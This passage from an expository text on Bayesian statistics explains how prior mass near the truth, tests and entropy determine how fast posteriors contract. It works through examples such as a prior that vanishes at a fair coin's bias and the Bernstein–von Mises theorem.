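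The statistician Sumio Watanabe's learning coefficient, λ, measures how much more. The prior mass within KL divergence t of the truth is proportional to $t^\lambda$, up to logarithmic factors, so B(ε) has mass of order $\varepsilon^{2\lambda}$. A regular model has λ = d/2, and a singular one usually has a smaller value. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) gives the formal definition, which uses the zeta function

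$$\zeta(z)=\int K(P_0,P_\theta)^z\,d\Pi(\theta)$$

The largest pole of this function, meaning the largest value of z at which it becomes infinite, is at −λ. To see why, suppose the mass within divergence t is exactly $t^\lambda$ for t between 0 and 1. The integral becomes

$$\int_0^1 t^z\,\lambda t^{\lambda-1}\,dt=\frac{\lambda}{z+\lambda}$$

which is infinite at z = −λ. If the pole is of higher order, the mass gains a power of ln(1/ε).

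Different points of the true set can have different local coefficients. *Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models* (2024) explains that the smallest of them is the learning coefficient of the whole model, provided the prior density is positive on the true set. This is because $t^\lambda$ shrinks most slowly where λ is smallest, so those points supply nearly all the mass for small t.

For the magnetic coin λ is 1/2, the same as for a regular model with one parameter, and the double pole multiplies the prior mass near the truth by a factor of ln(1/ε). If a and b are uniform between −0.71 and 0.71, so the bias can be anything from 0 to 1, then 33 per cent of the prior lies within 0.05 of a fair coin, and the rule gives about 220 tosses to learn the bias. Two separate coins with uniform priors also have two parameters, but they need about 970 observations for the same total KL divergence.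 If the magnetic coin is fair, no number of tosses will show whether the magnet or the coin is responsible.

In infinite-dimensional models the mass is exponentially small. Castillo (2008), in *Lower bounds for posterior rates with Gaussian process priors*, considers random curves made by adding up waves of higher and higher frequency, with random normal coefficients. A number α controls how quickly the coefficients shrink, and a larger α gives smoother curves. The prior mass within ε of the zero curve is roughly $\exp(-c\,\varepsilon^{-1/\alpha})$ for a constant c. If the true curve is at least as smooth as α assumes, the working rule gives

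$$n\approx \varepsilon^{-(2+1/\alpha)}$$

up to a constant. With α = 1, halving the error takes 8 times the data, compared with 4 times in a regular model.

A tiny prior mass near the truth doesn't necessarily mean the prior is poor. Ghosal and colleagues argue that if covering a model takes about exp(nε²) balls of radius ε, an evenly spread prior can put only about exp(−nε²) of its mass on each ball, which is just enough for the working rule. An uneven prior will put less on some balls, and if the truth is in one of those, learning it takes more observations. They add that exactly uniform priors do not exist in infinite-dimensional models, so the spread can only be approximately even.

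### A coin whose prior density vanishes at the truth

A prior on a single number can be just as slow. Mildner (2026), in *Asymptotics of Gibbs Posterior Measures on Infinite—Dimensional Hypothesis Spaces*, takes a fair coin and a prior on biases from 1/4 to 3/4 whose density is proportional to

$$\exp\!\big(-|\theta-\tfrac12|^{-m}\big)$$

The density is positive everywhere except at 1/2, where it falls to zero extremely fast. Every interval around the true bias still has positive prior probability, so the posterior is consistent. Mildner assumes m > 2, but the calculations below hold for any positive m.

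With m = 3, the biases within 0.05 of the truth have a prior mass of about $e^{-7942}$. At 0.005 nats per toss, the working rule gives about 1.6 million tosses. The table applies the rule to several priors and two levels of accuracy.

| Prior | Deficit at accuracy 0.05 | Tosses for 0.05 | Tosses for 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on [0, 1] | 2.3 nats | 460 | 19,600 |
| m = 1 | 19 nats | 3,800 | 510,000 |
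| m = 2 | 389 nats | 78,000 | 50 million |
| m = 3 | 7,942 nats | 1.6 million | 5 billion |

This coin is simple enough to find where the posterior is at each sample size. Let δ be the distance of a bias from 1/2. If about half the tosses are heads, the log-likelihood at δ is roughly 2nδ² below that of the truth, so apart from a constant the log of the posterior density is

$$-\delta^{-m}-2n\delta^2$$

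The first term pushes the posterior away from 1/2 and the second pulls it in. Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak:

$$\delta=\Big(\frac{m}{4n}\Big)^{1/(m+2)}$$

The posterior therefore lies at a distance of order $n^{-1/(m+2)}$ from the truth. For m = 3 this is $n^{-1/5}$, so halving the distance takes 32 times as many tosses. The working rule gives the same rate for Castillo's random curves with α = 1/3.

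The prior dominates at first. After 500 tosses with exactly 250 heads, the posterior still peaks at biases of 1/4 and 3/4, the farthest from the truth that the prior allows. The peaks are about 0.147 from the truth after 10,000 tosses and 0.059 after a million. They come within 0.05 of it after about 2.4 million tosses, roughly 1.5 times the working rule's figure of 1.6 million.

At 1.6 million tosses the peaks are at about 0.446 and 0.554, and a slight imbalance in the data determines which one dominates. One standard deviation in the number of heads is about 630. If the fair coin lands heads 630 times more than expected, or on 50.04 per cent of the tosses, the data favour 0.554 over 0.446 by about 275 nats. Nearly all the posterior probability is then around 0.554, with a standard deviation of about 0.0002, so the person is almost certain of a bias roughly 300 standard deviations from the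 true one. Shen and Wasserman describe the general problem: with too little prior mass near the truth, the likelihood "fails to wash out the prior".

Mildner uses the coin as a counterexample to Cosma Shalizi's 2009 theorem on convergence rates. The coin meets all the theorem's conditions, and its likelihood is well behaved. For every bias the prior allows, the average log-likelihood ratio per toss differs from its long-run value by at most ln 3 times the gap between the observed frequency of heads and 1/2. The theorem implies that the posterior concentrates within a distance of order $n^{-1/m}$ of the truth, but Mildner proves that the posterior probability of that neighbourhood goes to zero. The theorem's conditions don't require enough prior mass in the shrinking neighbourhood.

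### Too little mass nearby

The coin is an instance of a general result, whose proof needs only one more fact. Under the true distribution, the expected likelihood ratio of any hypothesis is at most 1:

$$E_0\!\left[\frac{p(X)}{p_0(X)}\right]=\sum_{x:\,p_0(x)>0}p_0(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)}\le\sum_x p(x)=1$$

The same holds for n observations together. Let A be any set of hypotheses. The numerator of its posterior probability is an average of likelihood ratios over A, weighted by the prior, so its expected value is at most Π(A). The denominator is D, which is at least $\Pi(B(\varepsilon))\,e^{-(1+C)n\varepsilon^2}$ except with probability 1/(C²nε²). In the exceptional case the posterior probability of A is still at most 1. Adding the two cases gives

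$$E_0\big[\Pi(A\mid X_1,\dots,X_n)\big]\;\le\;\frac{\Pi(A)}{\Pi(B(\varepsilon))}\,e^{(1+C)n\varepsilon^2}+\frac{1}{C^2n\varepsilon^2}$$

If nε² grows without limit and A has far less prior mass than $\Pi(B(\varepsilon))\,e^{-(1+C)n\varepsilon^2}$, both terms go to zero, and so does the posterior probability of A. In his lecture notes, Castillo presents this as a refinement of the rule that a set with prior probability zero has posterior probability zero. The posterior probability of A can go to zero even when A is a small neighbourhood of the truth. The hypotheses in A then fit the data best, but the slightly worse hypotheses in the larger neighbourhood B(ε) have so much more prior mass that they outweigh A in the posterior.

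For Mildner's coin with m = 3 and 1.6 million tosses, let B(ε) be the biases within 0.041 of the truth and A those within 0.03. The log prior mass of B(ε) is thousands of nats lower than under the uniform prior, but that of A is about 22,600 nats lower still. With C = 1, the exponential factor offsets only about 21,800 of those 22,600 nats, so the expected posterior probability of a bias within 0.03 of the truth is less than 1 in 10,000. The direct calculation put the posterior farther from the truth, at a distance of 0.054, but this argument needs no formula for the posterior. Applied at every sample size, it also proves that the posterior stays at least some multiple of $n^{-1/(m+2)}$ away from the truth.

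Castillo's 2008 paper uses a version of the inequality to show the same effect for random curves. In several examples, nearly all the posterior probability lies in a ring around the truth. The outer radius is given by the convergence rate, and the inner radius is smaller by a constant or logarithmic factor. For the coin, the ring is the two peaks on either side of 1/2. *Bayesian adaptation* (2014) applies a similar inequality to estimating a probability density. The prior mass near the true density is at most about $\exp(-c\,n^{2/7})$ for a constant c, while nε² grows only like $n^{1/5}$, apart from logarithms. The posterior therefore cannot contract as fast as the neighbourhood shrinks.

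Mildner proves a more general necessary condition, which also covers dependent observations and models that do not contain the truth. When the model contains the truth and the posterior is an ordinary Bayesian one, a shrinking neighbourhood loses all its posterior probability if its prior mass falls as fast as $e^{-\gamma n}$ for some positive γ. The sufficient condition requires a prior mass of at least $e^{-bn\varepsilon^2}$ for some constant b, and this bound is much larger than $e^{-\gamma n}$ when ε is small. Mildner leaves the cases in between open at that level of generality. For independent observations from a distribution in the model, the inequality above settles some of them, including the coin at distances of order $n^{-1/(m+2)}$.

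## Ruling out the rest of the model: tests, entropy and contraction theorems

Prior mass near the truth keeps the denominator of Bayes' theorem from being too small. For the posterior to concentrate, the numerator, summed over all the false hypotheses, must also become small relative to that denominator. The likelihood of any one false hypothesis falls quickly, but if there are enough of them, their sum can stay large for many observations.

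Suppose a machine produces random numbers spread uniformly between 0 and 1. The rival hypotheses divide this interval into 2,000 equal cells, and under each rival the numbers fall in only 1,000 of the cells, with double the density there. There are about $10^{600}$ such rivals, one for each choice of cells. Each observation has an even chance of landing in a cell that a given rival excludes, so the chance that 30 observations fail to rule out a rival named in advance is about one in a billion. But suppose the prior gives probability 1/2 to the uniform distribution and spreads the other half evenly over the rivals. After 30 observations in 30 different cells, the uniform distribution's posterior probability has risen only to about 55 per cent. The data rule out nearly all the rivals, but the likelihood of each remaining one is $2^{30}$ times that of the uniform distribution, which almost offsets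 the reduction in their number.

After 200 observations the posterior probability of the uniform distribution is typically about 95 per cent. With two million cells it would still be close to 50 per cent. So even when the prior puts half its mass exactly on the truth, no particular sample size is guaranteed to be enough, because the number of observations needed also depends on the size of the rest of the model.

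### Tests and their errors

The standard way to control the numerator is with a test, a rule that uses the data to decide between the truth and a set of alternatives. A test can raise a false alarm, rejecting the truth when it produced the data, or miss, accepting the truth when an alternative produced the data. The Bayesian never has to run the test. If a good one exists, the data are enough to distinguish the alternatives from the truth, and the likelihoods in Bayes' theorem will reflect this.

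For a single alternative P, a simple test rejects the truth if P has the higher likelihood. The false-alarm probability is the chance that the likelihood ratio is at least 1. By Markov's inequality, that chance is at most the expected square root of the ratio. The observations are independent, so this expectation is a product of n equal factors:

$$P_0^n\Big(\prod_{i=1}^n\frac{p(X_i)}{p_0(X_i)}\ge 1\Big)\le\Big(\sum_x\sqrt{p(x)\,p_0(x)}\Big)^n=\Big(1-\tfrac12h^2\Big)^n\le e^{-nh^2/2}$$

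Here h is the Hellinger distance between P and $P_0$, and the same bound holds for the probability of a miss. For a test of the 0.6 coin against the fair one, the bound is 0.6 per cent after 1,000 tosses, and the actual probability of a false alarm is about 0.07 per cent. Doubling the number of tosses squares the bound.

### Schwartz's theorem

Lorraine Schwartz combined tests with prior mass in 1965. Kleijn (2016), in *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits*, states the theorem for independent observations from a distribution $P_0$ in the model. Let U be an open neighbourhood of $P_0$. The posterior probability of U tends to 1, with probability 1, under two conditions:

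1. There are tests of $P_0$ against everything outside U whose false-alarm probability tends to zero, and whose probability of a miss tends to zero uniformly over the alternatives.
2. For every δ > 0, the prior gives positive probability to the distributions within KL divergence δ of $P_0$.

The first condition implies that the test errors can be made to shrink exponentially, although it doesn't specify a rate. If a test on 100 observations has both error probabilities below 10 per cent, one can split a longer sample into blocks of 100, test each block, and take a majority vote. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that an average of bounded independent quantities is far from its mean, then puts both error probabilities below $e^{-0.32k}$ for $k$ blocks.

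So the numerator falls at least as fast as $e^{-nD}$ for some positive D. The second condition keeps the denominator above $e^{-nc}$ for every positive c, once n is large enough. Choosing c smaller than D makes the ratio go to zero, which completes the proof. The prior mass near the truth can be tiny, because it is a fixed factor that the exponential decay eventually outweighs. For the same reason, the theorem gives consistency but no rate.

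Whether the tests exist depends on the neighbourhood. A weak neighbourhood restricts only the averages of finitely many bounded continuous functions, and sample averages can test those in any model. The second condition is then enough by itself, a result that *New approaches to Bayesian consistency* (Walker, 2004) also derives by another method. Hellinger neighbourhoods are harder to test. Most rivals in the random-number example give every sizeable interval nearly the right probability, so they are close to the uniform distribution in the weak sense, but every one of them is 0.77 away from it in Hellinger distance.

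### From one alternative to a whole model

The average of all those rivals is the uniform distribution, which is why they are hard to test as a group. Lucien Le Cam and Lucien Birgé proved that this difficulty does not arise for convex sets, which contain all mixtures of their members. If a convex set of alternatives lies at Hellinger distance at least h from the truth, some test has both error probabilities below $e^{-nh^2/2}$, however many distributions the set contains.

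The region outside a Hellinger ball is not convex, so Ghosal and colleagues cover it with small balls, which are convex, take a test for each, and reject the truth if any test does. Combining the tests doesn't increase the probability of failing to detect a true alternative, because only the test for the ball containing it has to work. But with N balls, the probability of a false alarm can be up to N times that for one ball, so the combined test is useful only if ln N is smaller than the exponent in the individual error probabilities.

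The number of balls of radius ε needed to cover a model is its covering number, and the logarithm of this number is its entropy. For a coin, the square roots of the two probabilities, √θ and √(1 − θ), are the coordinates of a point on a quarter of a unit circle, and Hellinger distance is the straight-line distance between such points. The quarter circle is 1.57 long and a ball of radius 0.05 covers about 0.1 of it, so 16 balls are enough and the entropy is 2.8 nats. At radius 0.01, the covering number is 79 and the entropy is 4.4 nats.

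The rivals in the random-number example have an entropy of about 1,382 nats at small radii, because each rival then needs its own ball. A test can reject the uniform distribution whenever at least one rival is still consistent with the data. This test always rejects the uniform distribution when a rival is true, and its false-alarm probability is at most the number of rivals times $2^{-n}$, which is below 2 per cent at n = 2,000. About 1,400 observations are typically enough to rule out every rival, because they fall in more than 1,000 cells. The Bayesian did well after about 200 observations, because the prior averages over the rivals, whereas the test rejects the uniform distribution if even one rival survives. Entropy bounds cover the worst case, so they can require much more data than the posterior needs.

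### The theorem of Ghosal, Ghosh and van der Vaart

Schwartz's argument compares a fixed D with a fixed c. To get a rate, both exponents must be tied to a radius $\varepsilon_n$ that shrinks with the sample size. The main theorem of Ghosal and colleagues does this for Hellinger distance, among others. Let $\varepsilon_n\to0$ with $n\varepsilon_n^2\to\infty$, let C be a positive constant, and let $\mathcal P_n$ be a subset of the model, called a sieve, which may grow with n. The conditions are

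$$\ln N(\varepsilon_n,\mathcal P_n)\le n\varepsilon_n^2$$

$$\Pi(\text{model outside }\mathcal P_n)\le e^{-(C+4)n\varepsilon_n^2}$$

$$\Pi(B(\varepsilon_n))\ge e^{-Cn\varepsilon_n^2}$$

where N is the covering number and B is the KL neighbourhood from the marginal likelihood bound. Then, for a large enough constant M, the posterior probability of the distributions at distance $M\varepsilon_n$ or more from the truth tends to zero.

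The sieve is needed because many models cannot be covered by finitely many Hellinger balls. One example is a model of normal observations with standard deviation 1 and an unknown mean that could be any real number. Under a standard normal prior, means beyond ±10 have a total probability of about $e^{-52}$, so we can take the means between −10 and 10 as the sieve, which 50 balls of radius 0.1 cover. With n = 1,000, ε = 0.1 and C = 1, nε² is 10. The entropy of the sieve is 3.9 nats, below the limit of 10, and the prior mass outside it is below the limit of $e^{-50}$. If the true mean is 0, the neighbourhood B(0.1) has prior mass 0.08, far above the required $e^{-10}$, so all three conditions hold.

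### How the exponents compete

The proof compares four quantities, each an exponential in nε². K denotes the constant in the exponent of the tests' error bound. For Hellinger balls whose radius is half the distance from their center to the truth, the bound for convex sets gives K = 1/8.

| Quantity | Size | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms of the combined test | about $e^{-(KM^2-1)n\varepsilon^2}$ at most | Number of balls times the error for one |
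| Numerator inside the sieve, when the test accepts the truth | $e^{-KM^2n\varepsilon^2}$ at most | Probability of a miss |
| Numerator outside the sieve | $e^{-(C+4)n\varepsilon^2}$ at most | Prior mass there |
| Denominator | $e^{-(C+2)n\varepsilon^2}$ at least | Prior mass near the truth |

When the test rejects the truth, the posterior probability of the distant region could be as high as 1, but this does no harm because false alarms become rare once KM² exceeds 1. When the test accepts the truth, each distant hypothesis contributes to the expected numerator only the probability that the test fails to detect it, because weighting data from the truth by the likelihood ratio gives the same average as drawing data from that hypothesis. Outside the sieve there may be no usable test, but the expected likelihood ratio is never more than 1, so that region contributes at most its prior mass.

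If we choose M so that KM² is at least C + 4, the expected numerator is at most $2e^{-(C+4)n\varepsilon^2}$. Dividing by the lower bound on the denominator gives $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$, which tends to zero.

The less mass the prior puts near the truth, the larger C must be, and the radius Mε grows roughly in proportion to √C. A poor prior therefore needs more observations to reach the same radius, but the constants are too crude to calculate how many. In the normal example, M has to be 6.3, and the theorem only places the posterior within about 1.3 of the true mean, allowing a 10 per cent chance that the denominator is unusually small. The actual posterior after 1,000 observations has a standard deviation of 0.03.

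The entropy condition is different because, in general, no choice of prior on the same model avoids it. Ghosal and colleagues show that a posterior contracting at rate ε always yields an estimator that converges at least as fast, up to a constant factor. The estimate is the distribution whose ε-ball holds the most posterior probability. This ball and the ε-ball around the truth each hold more than half the probability, so they overlap, and the estimate is within 2ε of the truth. The posterior therefore cannot contract faster, over the whole model, than the best estimator converges. For example, the entropy of decreasing densities on an interval with a fixed upper bound is of order 1/ε. Setting this equal to nε² gives a rate of $n^{-1/3}$, which is the best possible for any method, so halving the error takes eight times as much data even with a good prior.

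### The unneeded logarithm

The entropy condition adds the same unnecessary logarithm as the prior mass condition. In a model with d parameters, covering the model takes about $\varepsilon^{-d}$ balls of radius ε, so the condition is d ln(1/ε) ≤ nε², up to constants.

This treats the whole model as if it were as hard to rule out as the hypotheses just outside the ball. A second theorem by Ghosal and colleagues counts balls separately in each of the shells that remove the logarithm from the prior mass condition. For the coin, the shell between ε and 2ε from the truth needs at most four balls of radius ε/2, however small ε is. Covering the entire quarter circle takes 16 balls at radius 0.05 and 786 at radius 0.001. Shells farther out contain more balls, but the tests there are much stronger, with errors of order $e^{-Kj^2n\varepsilon^2}$ at distance jε. The sum over all shells stays small.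 The exact condition on their prior mass is

$$\frac{\Pi(P:\,j\varepsilon<d(P,P_0)\le2j\varepsilon)}{\Pi(B(\varepsilon))}\le e^{Kj^2n\varepsilon^2/2}$$

This no longer needs nε² to grow without limit, so ε can be a multiple of 1/√n.

The local version also changes what counts as a poor prior. If the normal mean again has a standard normal prior but its true value is 6, the prior mass of B(0.1) is about $10^{-9}$, a deficit of 20.5 nats. The working rule suggests 2,050 observations, but after 100 the posterior mean is only about 0.06 too low on average, less than one posterior standard deviation. The deficit is large because the prior density is 18 nats higher at a mean of 0 than at 6. But a mean of 0 loses an average of 18 nats of likelihood per observation relative to the true mean, so one observation typically cancels that advantage. A prior slows learning when its density rises steeply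 between the truth and hypotheses the data can barely distinguish from it.

### Brackets, square roots and dependent data

Shen and Wasserman bound the numerator by its largest term, the likelihood ratio of the best-fitting hypothesis outside a radius $r_n$. They bound this ratio by counting brackets, which are pairs of functions that enclose a density from above and below. This requires stronger assumptions than tests do, but the resulting rate is simply the larger of $r_n$, which depends on the model, and $\sqrt{t_n}$, which depends on the prior mass near the truth. A better prior therefore improves the guaranteed rate only until $\sqrt{t_n}$ has fallen to $r_n$.

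Walker does without a sieve. He cuts the region outside a Hellinger ball into countably many small pieces $A_j$ and follows the square root of each piece's numerator. On average, each new observation multiplies this square root by at most 1 − γ, where γ is positive and depends on how far the pieces are from the truth. After n observations the expected total is therefore at most

$$(1-\gamma)^n\sum_j\sqrt{\Pi(A_j)}$$

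If the square roots of the pieces' prior masses have a finite sum and the prior meets Schwartz's KL condition, the posterior is consistent in Hellinger distance. Masses proportional to 1/j³ meet the summability condition, but masses proportional to 1/j² don't, because their square roots are proportional to 1/j and have an infinite sum. The sum measures the size of the model, weighted by the prior. If k pieces share the whole mass equally, the sum is √k, and its logarithm is half of log k. Walker notes that the summability condition fails for Andrew Barron's counterexample, in which the prior meets the KL condition but the posterior is still inconsistent.

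Walker's condition allows a wider choice of priors. For densities built from cosine waves with independent normal coefficients, an earlier sieve argument needed the standard deviation of the jth coefficient to fall faster than 1/j². Walker's condition allows it to fall as any power of j faster than 1/j. Kleijn and Zhao (2017), in *Criteria for posterior consistency and convergence at a rate*, point out that Walker's condition also limits prior mass far from the truth, whereas Schwartz's theorem only requires a minimum near the truth, and that nobody had established a clear relationship between the two conditions.

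The data need not be independent either. Ghosal and van der Vaart (2007), in *Convergence rates of posterior distributions for noniid observations*, prove the local theorem for any data that allow tests with exponentially small errors. For independent observations made under different conditions, such as patients on different doses, the distance is the root mean square of the Hellinger distances for the separate observations. For Markov chains, in which each observation depends on the one before, they assume that the influence of past observations fades quickly enough. The KL divergence is now computed for the whole sample, and nearby hypotheses are those whose divergence from the truth is at most nε².

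### When no prior meets the KL condition

A standard example shows that the KL condition is sufficient but not necessary. The observations are uniform on an interval of length 1 that starts at an unknown point θ. Any two different intervals of this kind each contain values outside the other, so the KL divergence between their distributions is infinite. The KL neighbourhood of θ therefore contains only θ. To give it positive mass, a prior must put positive probability on that exact point, and no prior can do that for every real number.

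Yet θ is easy to learn. The data rule out every starting point above the smallest observation and every one below the largest observation minus 1. The remaining interval contains the true θ and has an average length of 2/(n + 1), about 0.02 after 100 observations. The likelihood is constant on this interval, so the posterior is the prior restricted to it. If the prior is standard normal and θ is 6, the prior density at the truth is 66 million times lower than at its peak. This doesn't increase the number of observations needed, because the data rule out the values the prior favours. The posterior contracts at the rate 1/n, faster than the usual 1/√n.

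Kleijn and Zhao give a second example, in which only the variance condition of Ghosal and colleagues fails. The observations are whole numbers k from 2 upwards, with probabilities proportional to $1/(k^a(\ln k)^3)$ for an unknown a of at least 1. If the true a is 1, the log-likelihood ratio against any larger a grows like ln k. Its mean is finite because the terms $1/(k(\ln k)^2)$ have a finite sum, but its mean square is infinite because the terms $1/(k \ln k)$ have an infinite sum. Kleijn and Zhao show that prior mass in ordinary KL neighbourhoods is enough here, given a mild integrability condition on the model.

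### Remote contiguity

Kleijn looks for the property these cases share. Let $Q_n$ be the distribution of data generated from a hypothesis that is itself drawn from the prior restricted to B, a set of hypotheses around the truth. Under $Q_n$, tests and the prior mass of B are enough to bound the posterior probability of a distant set V. The tests need to work only on average over the prior, and Kleijn proves that such tests exist exactly when the posterior itself comes to separate B from V, for almost every hypothesis under the prior.

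The data come from the truth, though, not from $Q_n$. Remote contiguity is the link between them. Let $a_n$ be a sequence tending to zero. The true distribution $P_{0,n}$ of n observations is $a_n$-remotely contiguous with respect to $Q_n$ if, for all events $E_n$,

$$\frac{Q_n(E_n)}{a_n}\to0\quad\text{implies}\quad P_{0,n}(E_n)\to0$$

So any event that is sufficiently rare under the average of the nearby hypotheses is also rare under the truth. If the tests are good enough, the event that the posterior favours V is sufficiently rare under that average. Kleijn's theorem on rates requires the test errors to be small compared with the prior mass of B, and remote contiguity to hold at the rate given by their ratio.

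A KL neighbourhood satisfies the definition at an exponential rate. If a hypothesis is within KL divergence c of the truth, then by the law of large numbers its likelihood ratio to the truth eventually stays above $e^{-nc'}$ for any c′ > c. An event much rarer than that under the hypothesis must therefore be improbable under the truth. For the uniform interval, Kleijn takes B to be the starting points from θ to θ + 1/n. The likelihood of the data under $Q_n$, relative to the truth, is then roughly n times the gap between θ and the smallest observation, capped at 1. This ratio doesn't shrink as n grows, so remote contiguity holds at every rate.

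The test for a starting point above θ + m/n rejects θ if every observation lies above θ + m/n. It always detects such a starting point, and its false-alarm probability under the hypotheses in B is at most about $e^{-(m-1)}$. Together with a mirror-image test for lower starting points, this shows that the posterior contracts at any rate slower than 1/n, provided the prior density is continuous and positive.

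Remote contiguity is a bigger advance as an explanation than as a practical tool. One of the main ways to verify it is to show that the likelihood ratio averaged over $B$ is unlikely to be much smaller than $a_n$. This bounds part of the denominator from below, which the KL condition was already designed to do. The new definition allows other ways of getting the bound, but we still have to find one for each model.

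### Measuring the posterior's distance from the truth directly

The need for tests also limits which distances a theorem can use to measure convergence. For example, a density with 1,000 ripples, each 1 per cent high, has a KL divergence of about 0.000025 nats from the uniform density, so 100,000 observations provide only about 2.5 nats of evidence to tell the two apart. But the slope of the rippled density reaches 63, while that of the uniform density is zero. Estimating slopes therefore requires a stronger distance, such as a Sobolev norm, which includes differences between derivatives, and good tests may not exist for that distance.

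Dolera, Favaro and Mainini (2022), in *Strong posterior contraction rates via Wasserstein dynamics*, replace the tests with the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance over which one must move probability to turn one distribution into another. Turning the posterior into a point mass at the true parameter θ₀ means moving all of it there. In the version based on squared distance, the cost is

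$$W=\Big(\int\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2\,d\Pi(\theta\mid X_1,\dots,X_n)\Big)^{1/2}$$

At most 1/M² of the posterior probability can lie more than MW from θ₀, so the expected value of W is a contraction rate. The bound on it uses a summary of the data that determines the posterior, such as the proportion of heads. By the triangle inequality, W is at most the distance from θ₀ to the posterior that would result if the summary equalled its long-run value, plus the distance that chance variation in the summary moves the posterior.

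For a uniform prior and 1,000 tosses of the 0.6 coin, the first part is the spread of the posterior after exactly 600 heads, about 0.0155. The second is about 0.012, the average error in the proportion of heads. Both shrink like 1/√n. In models like this one, where the log-likelihood is linear in the summary, the first part equals

$$\left(\frac{\int\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2e^{-nK(P_{\theta_0},P_\theta)}\,d\Pi(\theta)}{\int e^{-nK(P_{\theta_0},P_\theta)}\,d\Pi(\theta)}\right)^{1/2}$$

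This quantity is deterministic and depends only on the tradeoff between the prior and KL divergence. For Mildner's coin with m = 3, it is still 0.054 after 1.6 million tosses, compared with 0.0004 under a uniform prior.

The second part depends on how sensitive the posterior is to small changes in the data, and has been harder to control. The 2022 paper obtains optimal rates in finite-dimensional models, but its rates for infinite-dimensional density estimation are too slow, and the prior has to match features of the unknown truth. *On strong posterior contraction rates for Besov-Laplace priors* applies the method to curves observed with random noise.

 
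That 2024 paper used priors suited to curves with abrupt local changes, and reached the best possible rates in Sobolev norms.

Dolera, Favaro and Giordano (2026), in *Posterior contraction rates in Sobolev norms and Bayesian derivative estimation*, close the gap for a broad class of models with Gaussian priors, including density estimation. They avoid the earlier loss by measuring how the posterior moves in the strong norm but how the data vary in a weaker one. When a function of one variable and its prior both have smoothness β, the error in the $s$th derivative shrinks like $n^{-(\beta-s)/(2\beta+1)}$. With β = 3, halving the error in the function takes 5 times the data, and halving the error in its slope takes 11 times. If the prior has smoothness 5 instead, their bound for the slope weakens to $n^{-2/11}$, and halving that bound takes 45 times the data.

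Wasserstein distance can also measure convergence itself. In *Posterior asymptotics in Wasserstein metrics on the real line*, Chae and De Blasi (2020) study when the posterior concentrates on distributions close to the truth in this distance. Their consistency theorem requires limits on the tails in addition to Schwartz's KL condition, because a tiny probability placed very far away can make the distance large.

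## Models with few parameters: how the prior's influence shrinks with data

In a regular model with a fixed number of parameters, we can't use the contraction rate of 1/√n to tell a sensible prior from a poor one. But we know the posterior's limiting shape, and we can calculate how far a given prior shifts the posterior after n observations.

### The Bernstein–von Mises theorem

The Bernstein–von Mises theorem approximates the posterior, for large n, by a normal distribution that doesn't depend on the prior. Let θ₀ be the true parameter and θ̂ the maximum likelihood estimate, which for a coin is the observed proportion of heads. The Fisher information I measures how sharply the KL divergence rises around the truth: for θ near θ₀ the divergence is about ½I(θ − θ₀)². For a coin, I is 1/(θ₀(1 − θ₀)), which is 4 if the coin is fair. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises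 theorem under misspecification*, state the theorem in this form:

$$E_{\theta_0}\,\sup_B\Big|\,\Pi(B\mid X_1,\dots,X_n)-N\big(\hat\theta,\tfrac{1}{nI}\big)(B)\Big|\to0$$

The second term is the probability of B under a normal distribution with mean θ̂ and variance 1/(nI). Because of the supremum, the difference between the two probabilities goes to zero uniformly over all sets B.

The model must be smooth, and different parameter values must give different distributions, which rules out singular models like the magnetic coin. The prior density must be continuous and positive near θ₀. The prior for Mildner's coin fails that condition because its density is zero at θ₀. A uniform prior on biases from 0 to 0.5 also fails it if the coin is fair, because the density drops to zero at θ₀. The posterior then looks like a normal curve with one side cut off, however many tosses there are.

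The first part of Kleijn and van der Vaart's proof covers only parameter values within a fixed multiple of 1/√n of the truth. There the log-likelihood is nearly quadratic, which gives the posterior its normal shape. The prior density is nearly the same at all these values, so it cancels between the numerator and denominator of Bayes' theorem. The second part uses contraction at the rate 1/√n to show that hardly any posterior probability lies farther away.

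Laplace found early versions of the result in the nineteenth century. Sergei Bernstein and Richard von Mises proved others in 1917 and 1931, and Lucien Le Cam gave the theorem its name in 1953. Castillo describes it as a central limit theorem for the posterior. Its main practical consequence is that, with enough data, a 95 per cent credible interval (one that holds 95 per cent of the posterior probability) contains the truth in about 95 per cent of repeated experiments, for any prior that meets the theorem's conditions. This can fail if the model is misspecified, because the normal limit may then have the wrong width.

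*Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (2026) replaces the usual technical conditions with the assumption that the log posterior density is concave. *A semi-parametric Bernstein-von Mises theorem at rate $n^{-3/2}$ for frequency estimation* (2026) covers a signal whose frequency and shape are both unknown. The posterior for the frequency narrows like $n^{-3/2}$, much faster than the usual $n^{-1/2}$, and the frequency's prior still needs only a density that is continuous and positive at the true value. The number of parameters, d, matters more. According to *A Bernstein-von Mises Theorem for Generalized Fiducial Distributions* (2024), recent finite-sample versions of the theorem need n to be much larger than d², so a model with 100 parameters needs far more than 10,000 observations.

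### Why the shift is of order 1/n

The theorem doesn't give the sample size at which the prior stops mattering. For that we need the size of the prior's effect before it disappears. Write w(θ) for the prior density. Near the truth, apart from a constant, the log of the posterior density is about

$$\ln w(\theta)-\frac{nI}{2}(\theta-\hat\theta)^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak:

$$\theta-\hat\theta\approx\frac{1}{nI}\,\frac{d}{d\theta}\ln w(\theta)$$

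The prior shifts the center of the posterior by the slope of the log prior density multiplied by the posterior variance. With n observations, the variance and therefore the shift are of order 1/n, while the width of the posterior is of order 1/√n. Quadrupling the data cuts the shift to a quarter and the width to half, so the shift halves relative to the width.

This calculation requires the log prior density to be differentiable. If the density is only continuous, the shift still becomes small compared with the posterior's width, but it may not be of order $1/n$. For the signal's frequency, whose posterior variance is of order $n^{-3}$, a smooth prior would shift the estimate by only about $n^{-3}$.

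### A confident prior in the wrong place

Suppose a coin is fair, but someone has a Beta(90, 10) prior on its probability of heads. This prior has mean 0.9 and standard deviation 0.03, so the person is confident and wrong. After s heads in n tosses, the posterior is Beta(90 + s, 10 + n − s). The prior therefore has the same effect as starting with almost no opinion and seeing 100 tosses, 90 of them heads.

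On average half the new tosses are heads, so the posterior mean is too high by

$$\frac{90+n/2}{100+n}-\frac12=\frac{40}{100+n}$$

The slope formula gives nearly the same answer. At a bias of 0.5, the log prior density has slope 160. Dividing this by nI = 4n gives 40/n.

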